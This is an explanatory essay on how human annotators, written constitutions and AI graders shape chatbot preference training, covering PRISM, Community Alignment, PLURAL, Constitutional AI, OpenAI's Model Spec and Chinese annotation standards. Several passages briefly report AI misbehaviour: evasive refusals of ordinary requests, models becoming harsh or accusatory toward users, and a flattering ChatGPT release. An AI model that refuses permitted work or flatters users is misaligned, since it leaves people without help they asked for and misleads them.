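Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for different groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven in Africa. The rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. The open model Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in those without a set theme, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

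Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the ten best models depended heavily on who was drawn. The regional groups are much smaller than the full sample, so a jump of seven places may be weak evidence of what raters in Africa or Asia prefer.

The researchers also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples from the UK and US participants, found the model each sample rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the United States, samples of 100 men chose worse models for the population than samples of 100 people drawn from everyone.

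Samples of 100 White Americans seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative samples of the same size, but worse ones for non-White participants. An employer that measured only average satisfaction would therefore have had no reason to recruit a wider range of raters.

Even the most popular model in the US sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time it appeared among the opening answers, usually against three others. These experiments involve choosing among finished models, so they don't show how much a different pool of raters would change a model in training.

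### Community Alignment: how much people and models vary

Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), started with a problem that recruitment can't solve. The researchers, most of them at Meta, suspected that the answers annotators choose from are too similar to reveal what the annotators want.

The Community Alignment researchers first had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and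 one in the middle.

Most of the requests used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the scales.

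In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. People's scores were spread around the middle, and only 41% of people were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores. The models varied more in other languages, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure makes the mismatch look larger than it probably is. The main analysis excludes every case in which someone picked Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. The share was lower elsewhere, but even in India it was 35%, above the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people two options on that side. That is a sensible reason, but many people outside the 41% seem to have been content with the default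 answer much of the time.

Leaving out those choices also makes individual scores noisy. If the two scales had equal numbers of requests, a typical American's score on each is based on only about three choices. Scores run from 0 to 1, and someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would score below 0.25 or above 0.75 about 30% of the time. Some of the variation in people's scores is therefore random error, but the narrow range of the models' answers is not.

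The five countries had similar distributions of scores. On everyday requests, people differed much more within countries than between them, so an employer would not capture most of this variety just by adding countries.

### Why a diverse pool learns little from similar answers

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose an employer recruits 50 annotators from each group, but the model mentions faith in only 4% of its answers. The researchers' measurements suggest roughly that rate, since 15% of their sets of four answers contained at least one traditional answer.

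If the employer samples two answers independently, both are secular 92% of the time. In those cases, religious annotators can't choose the religious answer they want, so they choose the warmer or clearer one, as the secular annotators do. The two groups' labels may agree almost perfectly, and the employer could easily conclude that its diverse pool doesn't disagree about religion, even though these pairs gave annotators no way to express that disagreement.

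Only about 8% of the pairs contain one answer that mentions faith and one that doesn't, so the employer would have to pay for about 13 comparisons to get one that reveals anything about this preference. It could collect more labels, but on many prompts the model may never mention faith.

The low starting probability also limits the last step of training. Even if the reward model learns that 70% of annotators prefer the answer that mentions faith, training at β = 0.5 would raise that answer's probability from 4% to only about 18%.

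Using more models doesn't help much if they all favor similar values. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably increase the range of values either. Four answers can use quite different words and still give the same advice.

### Asking one model for different answers

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They give a model a short instruction to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. The model can then take account of the answers it has already written, whereas in ordinary sampling it writes each one separately.

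In one example, a user is procrastinating and wants to chat. GPT-4o's four ordinary answers all begin with "Of course!", and most ask what is on the user's mind. With the new instruction, GPT-4o agrees to chat in one answer, offers to talk through the task in another, suggests working for five minutes in a third, and points out in a fourth that life isn't all about productivity. An annotator's choice among these shows something about her attitude to work.

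Across the models, this method raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer reflecting survival values from 30% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the variety improved training. They took opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: ordinary ones from a single Llama model, the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and deliberately varied ones from the same Llama model. GPT-4o labelled each set according to one value at a time, for example by always preferring the most traditional answer. They trained models on these labels and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, where 50% means no change.

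| Value that the labels favour | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Labels that always favoured tradition produced a clearly more traditional model when the answers were varied, but had no effect when they were ordinary answers from one model. The researchers tried four methods with two sizes of Llama, and the varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples instead of training it.

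GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, labelled the answers in this experiment, and it applied one value consistently. Real annotators also care about accuracy, length and tone, and sometimes contradict themselves. GPT-4o also graded the results, which is a fair way to test whether the labels contain enough information to learn from, but the gains from human labels would probably be smaller.

### Whom Meta managed to recruit

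Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five survey countries. The annotators worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same question, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator.

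Meta wanted annotators who matched the users of generative AI in each country by age, gender, education and ethnicity, but its supplier couldn't deliver this. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The task instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the supplier's staff could check them. This excluded people who spoke only Hindi or Portuguese, even though the answers were in those languages.

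In India, 69% of the annotators were men, 74% were under 35, and more than 80% had completed some form of higher education. Meta ran a second round of recruitment to reach missing groups. It gave up on balancing education, but selected a subset of 2,215 people across the five countries that came close to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

The selection did not balance politics either. Among all the American annotators, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. In the balanced subset, the figures were 34% and just under 15%. An employer can match annotators to a population on three traits and still have a group whose politics differ from that population's, which matters when they rate political answers.

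PRISM has similar gaps. It recruited only English speakers, through Prolific. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of its participants were White and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. Prolific has hardly any participants in some countries. Agarwal and colleagues wanted evaluators for their own models in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the platform had too few.

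Money is probably a smaller obstacle for a large AI company. PRISM paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes of work, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500 people, before fees. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, which is a guess, wages for the labels would have totaled about $330,000 to $1 million. Checking the work adds to the cost. Meta gave every annotator ten practice tasks and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks.

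### Diverse and representative pools

A diverse pool of raters includes enough people from many different groups to show each group's views, while a representative pool includes groups in the same proportions as a particular population. An employer should recruit a diverse pool if it wants to discover what people disagree about or what a small group needs. It needs a representative pool if it wants to know how many people hold each view or to give the public a say in a decision.

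Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a country, and 60% of its members prefer answer A to answer B. A representative sample of 100 people contains about five of them. With five, there is a 32% chance that most choose B. If the employer instead recruits 51 members of the minority alongside the 95 other raters, the chance that most of the minority raters choose B falls to about 7%. But if it counts everyone's votes equally, a group that is 5% of the population has about a third of the votes.

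The employer can avoid this by recruiting extra members of small groups and giving each of their labels less weight when it estimates the view of the whole country. To do so, it must record who gave each label, as both projects do, and decide which population the weights should match. A company could use PRISM as evidence of what Africans want from a chatbot, but the African participants have no authority to speak for the continent, since nobody chose them to do so.

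PRISM's UK and US samples of about 300 people each approximately match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas so that each world region would have a similar number of participants. The national samples suit questions about British or American opinion, but combining all participants' preferences into one vote would give the two countries far more influence than their share of the world's population.

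Even in a perfectly representative sample, the majority can outvote a minority, so the result still depends on how the employer combines the labels.

### Labels made from national surveys

Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of recruitment by using an existing international survey of values, which had nationally representative samples. Their dataset, PLURAL, starts from the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into imaginary requests to a chatbot, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, but none of the 2,000 people saw any of the replies.

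The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for five countries. On a benchmark of cultural attitudes, these versions came 16 to 28% closer to their country's profile than the original model. Versions trained on Community Alignment instead improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. This isn't quite a fair test of Community Alignment, because Meta designed it to capture differences among individuals, and the benchmark measures national averages from surveys of middle managers.

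The trained versions still resembled one another, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. A simpler method that imitates the preferred answers kept 30%. So training can remove most of the real differences between groups in a dataset.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people want from an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that the values on which countries differ in the World Values Survey hardly distinguished them when people chose among everyday chatbot answers. PLURAL might therefore exaggerate national differences. It also keeps views that an employer may not want to reward, such as the belief that men should have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave it to others to decide whether to reward such views.

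### What the employer still controls

Community Alignment told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value. Commercial guidelines usually tell annotators to apply the company's values instead of their own. If xAI gave its "hard yes" sample to all 3,603 annotators and they followed it, their labels on that question would be much the same as those of xAI's own tutors.

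PRISM participants gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to refusals. In its 2023 guidelines, OpenAI told reviewers to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. An annotator who followed them might have had to choose an answer that many PRISM participants would have marked down. Recruiting a wider range of annotators would not have changed which answer fit the guidelines. Users' immediate reactions aren't necessarily a better standard than the guidelines, as the flattering version of ChatGPT showed.

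Meta also influenced Community Alignment without telling annotators what to prefer. It used Llama to generate the shared prompts, with an instruction to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the shared prompts, which best show how people disagree, mostly leave them out. The same Llama model generated all the answers, so annotators could choose only among the views it produced, and a view common in rural India, for example, might not be among them.

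Newer projects continue to widen the range of raters and languages. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers, mostly in French. The project plans to add European languages that existing datasets neglect, collecting tens of thousands of votes in each, and may let users volunteer some information about themselves. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Community Alignment and PLURAL alongside several new training methods.

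It is unclear whether any company has trained a commercial assistant on this data. The PRISM paper (Kirk et al.) and the Community Alignment paper (Zhang et al.) present their datasets as resources for research, and neither reports that a company has trained a product on them. Meta is the most obvious candidate, since its researchers built Community Alignment and used Llama to write the answers. But anyone can download the dataset, and a company that used it would not have to tell the annotators.

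## Written principles and AI feedback in place of annotators

If guidelines determine many labels in advance, an employer could give the guidelines to a language model instead of to annotators. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a short list of written principles, called a "constitution", to judge which answers are harmful. Annotators had previously made those judgments.

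### Criticism, revision and comparison

The method in *Constitutional AI* starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it complied with most harmful requests. In the first stage, the researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had written the rest. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then tell the assistant to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They tell it to rewrite the answer, and it advises the user against hacking. The researchers had the assistant criticise and revise its answer four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random, and trained a base model to imitate the revised answers.

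In the second stage, the newly trained model generates two answers to a prompt. Another model, which Anthropic calls the feedback model, receives the conversation, both answers and one principle. For example, the principle may be to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities become the preference label, so if it assigns 80% to answer A, the label is 80% for A and 20% for B. Anthropic then fits a reward model to these labels and trains the assistant against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

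When the researchers had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability near 100%. By the formulas used earlier, a 99% label gives a reward gap of 4.6, and at β = 0.5 the assistant would almost never give the other answer. The researchers got better results by limiting these labels to between 40 and 60%. A 60% label gives a gap of 0.41, and the assistant then gives the favoured answer 69% of the time. So even when the principles are fixed, the employer decides how strongly each label affects the reward.

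### What annotators still contributed

Constitutional AI replaced annotators' judgements of harm with a feedback model's, but kept annotators' judgements of helpfulness. People supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and the feedback model supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, so about 43% of the labels were still human. Annotators may also have influenced the AI labels, because in the version where the feedback model wrote out its reasoning, that model was the helpful assistant, which Anthropic had trained on annotators' choices.

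AI feedback concentrated the employer's influence over harmlessness in a few written principles. Anthropic's researchers say they wrote theirs in an "ad hoc" way, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles in future. Changing a policy used to require new guidelines and a good deal of paid labeling, perhaps months of it. With AI feedback, the company can edit a sentence and have the model label everything again. Anthropic did roughly this when some of its models became too harsh, or told people who had sent provocative prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. They thought the answers improved, but they didn't measure the effect.

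Anthropic's researchers had also tested whether language models could recognise good answers, using 438 comparisons that the researchers had written. OpenAI had screened InstructGPT's annotators in much the same way, by checking their choices against those of its researchers. A feedback model is therefore a cheap extension of the designers, in Coyne's sense of the term.

The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The human labels came from the earlier task, which favoured evasive answers. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one. The assistant trained on AI labels may have scored better largely because those labels fitted the new instructions, so the result doesn't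 show that a model labels harm better than people do. A fairer comparison would have had people label the same pairs under the same principles.

It is also unclear how much the wording of the principles mattered. In the first stage, using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Larger models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the criticism and asked directly for a revision, and the criticisms were often inaccurate. The models probably relied heavily on a general idea of harm they already had. But many of the 16 principles were nearly the same, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of a sharply different one. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles were enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control.

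### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic later published a constitution for Claude, its commercial assistant, in the form of a list of principles. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice on online safety and other organisations' principles. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. It has Claude use this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

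OpenAI's Model Spec has grown since its first draft in 2024 into a system of ranked rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hard rules apply to everyone, while users and developers can change the defaults. For example, ChatGPT should insult a user who asks for it in fun, even though a default rule discourages abuse, but nobody can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The document openly includes the company's own interests, since one of the three goals in its introduction is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate".

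The Spec covers some influences unrelated to annotators. In it, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Changing Grok's system prompt shifted its political answers within days, which no rule for annotators would have prevented.

OpenAI describes the Spec as an interface and leaves out most of the training methods behind it, so readers can't learn from it how many labels come from people and how many from models. The documents Chalkidis surveyed don't give this split for current commercial assistants either. People still do some of the work, as Project Lily showed in 2026.

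The use of AI feedback is easier to see in open models. Apertus is a Swiss family of language models whose developers publish their training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that an existing reward model scored answers to ordinary prompts, while a language model scored answers to controversial ones against a set of written values. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, classified which prompts were ideologically controversial. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model scored 6,235,908 answers for the next version. At one minute per answer, people would have needed more than 100,000 hours.

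### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Someone still has to write the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked members of the public to do it. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

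Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers started the list with 21 statements, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

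To choose among them, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.48. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

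*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose would govern. The objection is only partly right, because either of the two groups can block a statement. But a minority spread across both groups has no such protection. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes.

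The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. They kept the changes small and had several people do the merging independently, but the public's influence still depended on the researchers' decisions about what to exclude, combine and rephrase.

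About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. It also tended, more than Anthropic's, to describe what an assistant should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human helpfulness labels, the prompts and the random seeds. The researchers can therefore attribute differences between the models to the text of the constitutions, although they can't rule out chance variation with only one training run for each.

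The models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the other model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their ratings put the models 22 points apart on a harm measure, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. That gap was only just statistically significant, and it is hard to tell which model did better because the paper's table calls the measure harmfulness while its text calls it harmlessness.

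The models differed most clearly in social bias. When a question didn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something wrong, the public model relied on stereotypes less often in all nine categories tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

On US opinion surveys, the public model, which was based on input from a representative sample of Americans, matched every political group's answers 2 to 3 points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined more often to give political opinions. People may hold strong opinions and still want an impartial assistant, so they don't necessarily want one that matches their survey answers.

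The models also answered some prompts differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the other refused to answer. The researchers designed these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

### What OpenAI took from its survey

OpenAI compared public preferences with its existing written principles instead of asking people to write new ones. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Three of the answers reflected different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the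 fourth.

The Model Spec Ranker, a model based on GPT-5 Thinking, used the Model Spec to rank the same answers as the participants, who did not have to read the Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had earlier learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. It might therefore have often agreed with participants even without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be poor evidence that the public supports the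 document.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that participants wanted ChatGPT to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

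Proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, lists some of the results:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rule on political content | Adopted | ChatGPT may write such content for a broad audience on any political subject, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their particular characteristics |
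| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

A developer can have sensible reasons to decline a popular proposal. OpenAI says its data couldn't capture the risk of mass manipulation, for example, and someone who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million tailored messages. But the change in the table that OpenAI adopted clarifies a rule, while it deferred the two more permissive changes. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

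In Coyne's terms, OpenAI collected evidence but kept the authority. Coyne suggests asking a group with authority questions such as whether a system should be able to produce an answer, which differs from asking which answer each person prefers. In "Collective Constitutional AI," Huang and colleagues came closer to giving participants authority, since they told them that their statements would become rules for a chatbot. But the resulting model was experimental, and the paper does not report any commitment by Anthropic to adopt the public's constitution for Claude.

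### Reading and testing a public text

The main argument for written principles is that people can understand and debate them. *Constitutional AI* points out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, even when a company publishes them. A sentence in the Model Spec is easier to criticise. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI classifies a reply that first demands an ethical justification as a violation. A user who gets such a reply can therefore tell that OpenAI did not intend it. Before Business Insider's report, Grok users could not check answers against xAI's confidential guidelines.

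Outsiders can also test whether a model follows a published rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI released for this purpose. The company reports that newer models comply better than older ones, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules. The launch of the flattering version of ChatGPT showed the need for such tests. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their models followed their constitutions, and in 2025 *C3AI* still described obedience to specific principles as not yet investigated.

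Publishing the Spec doesn't show how labelers interpret it. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which also needs case law to settle particular disputes. It says the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to different rankings depending on how one reads it. Whoever labels the answers has to decide, for example, whether an essay defending a conspiracy theory counts. The public doesn't see the thousands of decisions like this that give the rule its meaning in training.

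Replacing annotators also removes people who can object. The public learned about the instructions behind Grok and Project Lily partly because workers talked to reporters. An annotator who finds a guideline unfair can argue with it, ignore it, leak it or quit. If xAI had given its "hard yes" sample to a feedback model, no tutor would have needed to see it. *Constitutional AI* warns that its methods make it easier to train harmful systems and to release models that people have not thoroughly observed. Publishing the principles reduces this problem, as long as the company gives its graders no other instructions.

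### One grader for every label

An AI grader can apply the same text to millions of answers without fatigue, but any bias it has will affect all of them. Suppose a principle asks for the more impartial of two answers about the minimum wage. If a hundred annotators split evenly, training leaves the assistant's starting probabilities unchanged. If a feedback model assigns one answer a 65% preference every time, training at β = 0.5 would raise that answer's share from 50% to 78%. More labels from the same model would not correct this. The bias may come from the grader's base model, as reward models built on Llama and Gemma showed, and the employer may not know about it.

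The scores behind *Apertus 1.5* suggest that a grader may also fail to keep its criteria apart. Its developers asked the Qwen model to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including helpfulness. They requested each rating separately so the model couldn't copy one to the next, but the ratings still correlated at between 0.838 and 0.916 across the 6.2 million answers. At that level, a single underlying score would account for roughly 88 to 94% of the variation in the four ratings. *Apertus 1.5* describes their average as close to a single axis of quality.

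This could be a bias towards answers that make a good general impression, or it could be accurate, since an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others. The developers could test which by adding a false statement to a helpful answer and checking whether only the relevant rating falls. The result concerns quality and is not evidence of whether Qwen has a political or moral leaning. An employer that writes separate principles may expect a model to weigh them separately, but if the grader merges them into one impression, editing a principle may change less than the employer intended.

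The employer could check for both problems by giving the same principles and answers to graders built on different base models, and by having people label a sample using the same principles. OpenAI recommends comparing base models for its own ranker, to see whether some readings of the Spec favour particular perspectives. Where the graders disagree, the label depends on which grader the employer chooses, not on the principles alone.

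## Government rules on annotation in China, the United States and the European Union

An employer's annotation guidelines may reflect what a government wants as well as what the company wants. China regulates annotation directly and lists content that annotators' preferred answers may not contain. The US government uses its purchasing power to demand neutral models, and the European Union requires developers to document how they trained their models.

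### China's duties for employers and suppliers

Seven Chinese agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023), which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that uses human annotators must write clear, specific guidelines, check samples of the labels and teach annotators about the law. The guidelines must also meet the Measures' other requirements, which include upholding "Core Socialist Values", excluding content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and preventing discrimination by race, sex or faith.

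Chinese regulators can require a company to explain its annotation guidelines during an inspection, but must keep its commercial secrets confidential. They can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The final version of the rules omits an earlier provision for fines, according to *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a summary by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

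A national standard has filled in the details since November 2025. The *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) applies to whoever organises the annotation, whether that is the AI company or a supplier. It distinguishes functional labels, which teach a model to perform tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid harmful answers. The work then proceeds as follows:

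1. The organiser writes separate guidelines for the two kinds of label, with examples of good and bad answers.
2. Annotators take a course and a test on the law, the guidelines and how to recognise risky content. Only those who pass may work, and they must retrain regularly and whenever the guidelines change significantly.
3. One person labels an item and a different person reviews it. If several annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision or rejects the item.
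4. A supervisor checks samples of everyone's work.

When annotators disagree, a single arbitrator chooses a winner, and the disagreement disappears from the data. A standard reward model would instead turn the divided vote into a smaller reward gap. Arbitration is sensible if the annotators disagree about a fact, but it loses information if they want different things.

A reviewer must approve every safety label, and if more than 5% of a batch's safety labels fail the safety check, the organiser must discard them all. This gives suppliers a strong reason to be cautious. If each label in a batch of 1,000 has an independent 4% chance of failing, the supplier loses the batch about 5% of the time, but at a 6% chance this rises to about 90%. An annotator who is unsure whether an answer is acceptable would do better to choose a blander answer.

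### How core socialist values reach a preference label

A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography and "false and harmful information". The others include nine kinds of discrimination, breaches of copyright and privacy, and answers that contradict mainstream science.

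A short clause on preference labels combines the two standards. Neither the preferred answer in safety annotation nor a functional label may contain any safety risk, so the limit also applies to ordinary questions.

The printed examples are uncontroversial, and many Western companies would choose the same winners. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software. The winning answer is a refusal that recommends legal alternatives, and the losing answer offers download links. In another, the winning answer explains why a perpetual motion machine is impossible, while the losing one gives instructions for building it.

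The same clause has a different effect on political questions. Suppose a user asks why a Chinese dam went over budget, and one answer blames corrupt officials while another blames steel prices. Suppose also that 70 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer because it has better evidence. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, the assistant blames officials 84% of the time. But if reviewers decide that this answer harms the national image, and 95 of the 100 final labels favour steel prices, the share falls to 0.3%.

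The state's list does not define harm to the national image, so the employer decides what counts. An employer that fears losing its service will probably interpret the term broadly. Annotators are then an extension of the company, in Coyne's sense, as it applies the state's list.

An assistant can't pass the official tests by avoiding politics. The standard sets out two banks of test questions. The assistant must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank and at most 5% in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". In a sample of its answers to a separate bank, at least 90% must be free of all 31 risks. Filters that block an answer after the model has written it don't count towards this figure, so the employer has to change the model itself. The standard suggests safety labels as one method.

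### How strict the Chinese standards are

GB/T 45674 and GB/T 45654 are both recommended standards, as the "T" in their numbers indicates. But GB/T 45654 is meant to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion. The Interim Measures make this registration compulsory, so a company has good reason to follow the standard.

Assessors check annotation mostly by reading documents. They look for training records, check at least ten sets of task records to confirm that different people did the labelling and the reviewing, and verify that someone approved each safety label. Checking whether the guidelines cover all 31 risks is optional.

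Chinese authorities relaxed several requirements before finishing the annotation standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), recommended that safety labels make up at least 30% of the labels for fine-tuning. The final text recommends 3% of all labels and at least 200 for each risk. Across all 31 risks, the minimum of 200 adds up to 6,200 labels, which is more than 3% of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 labels. The draft also barred anyone from holding two roles in the same task, whereas the final version only separates labelling from review. The draft listed three drafting organisations, none of them an AI company. The final text lists dozens, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, and these companies may have argued for the changes.

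According to the standard's introduction, regulation is justified because incomplete guidelines, poor management and unclear checks can introduce new risks during annotation. Much of what the standard requires is good practice anywhere. For example, a second reader might have caught the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers. The list of forbidden content is also public, whereas xAI's political guidelines became known only through a leak.

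The main criticism is that the standards treat political criticism as a safety problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the draft, writes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the companion standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

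It is hard to tell whether the annotation rules have changed any model, because the companion standard also directs companies to filter illegal content out of all their training data. A model trained on little criticism of the Party may produce little of it, whatever the annotators do. A developer could measure the annotators' effect by comparing models trained on labels made under guidelines with and without the political risks.

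Any effect could also reach beyond China. The Swiss developers of Apertus used Alibaba's Qwen models to identify controversial prompts and, for a later version, to score millions of answers. If Chinese rules had influenced Qwen's judgements, those scores could have carried the influence into Apertus, which no Chinese regulator had inspected, although nobody has shown that they did.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

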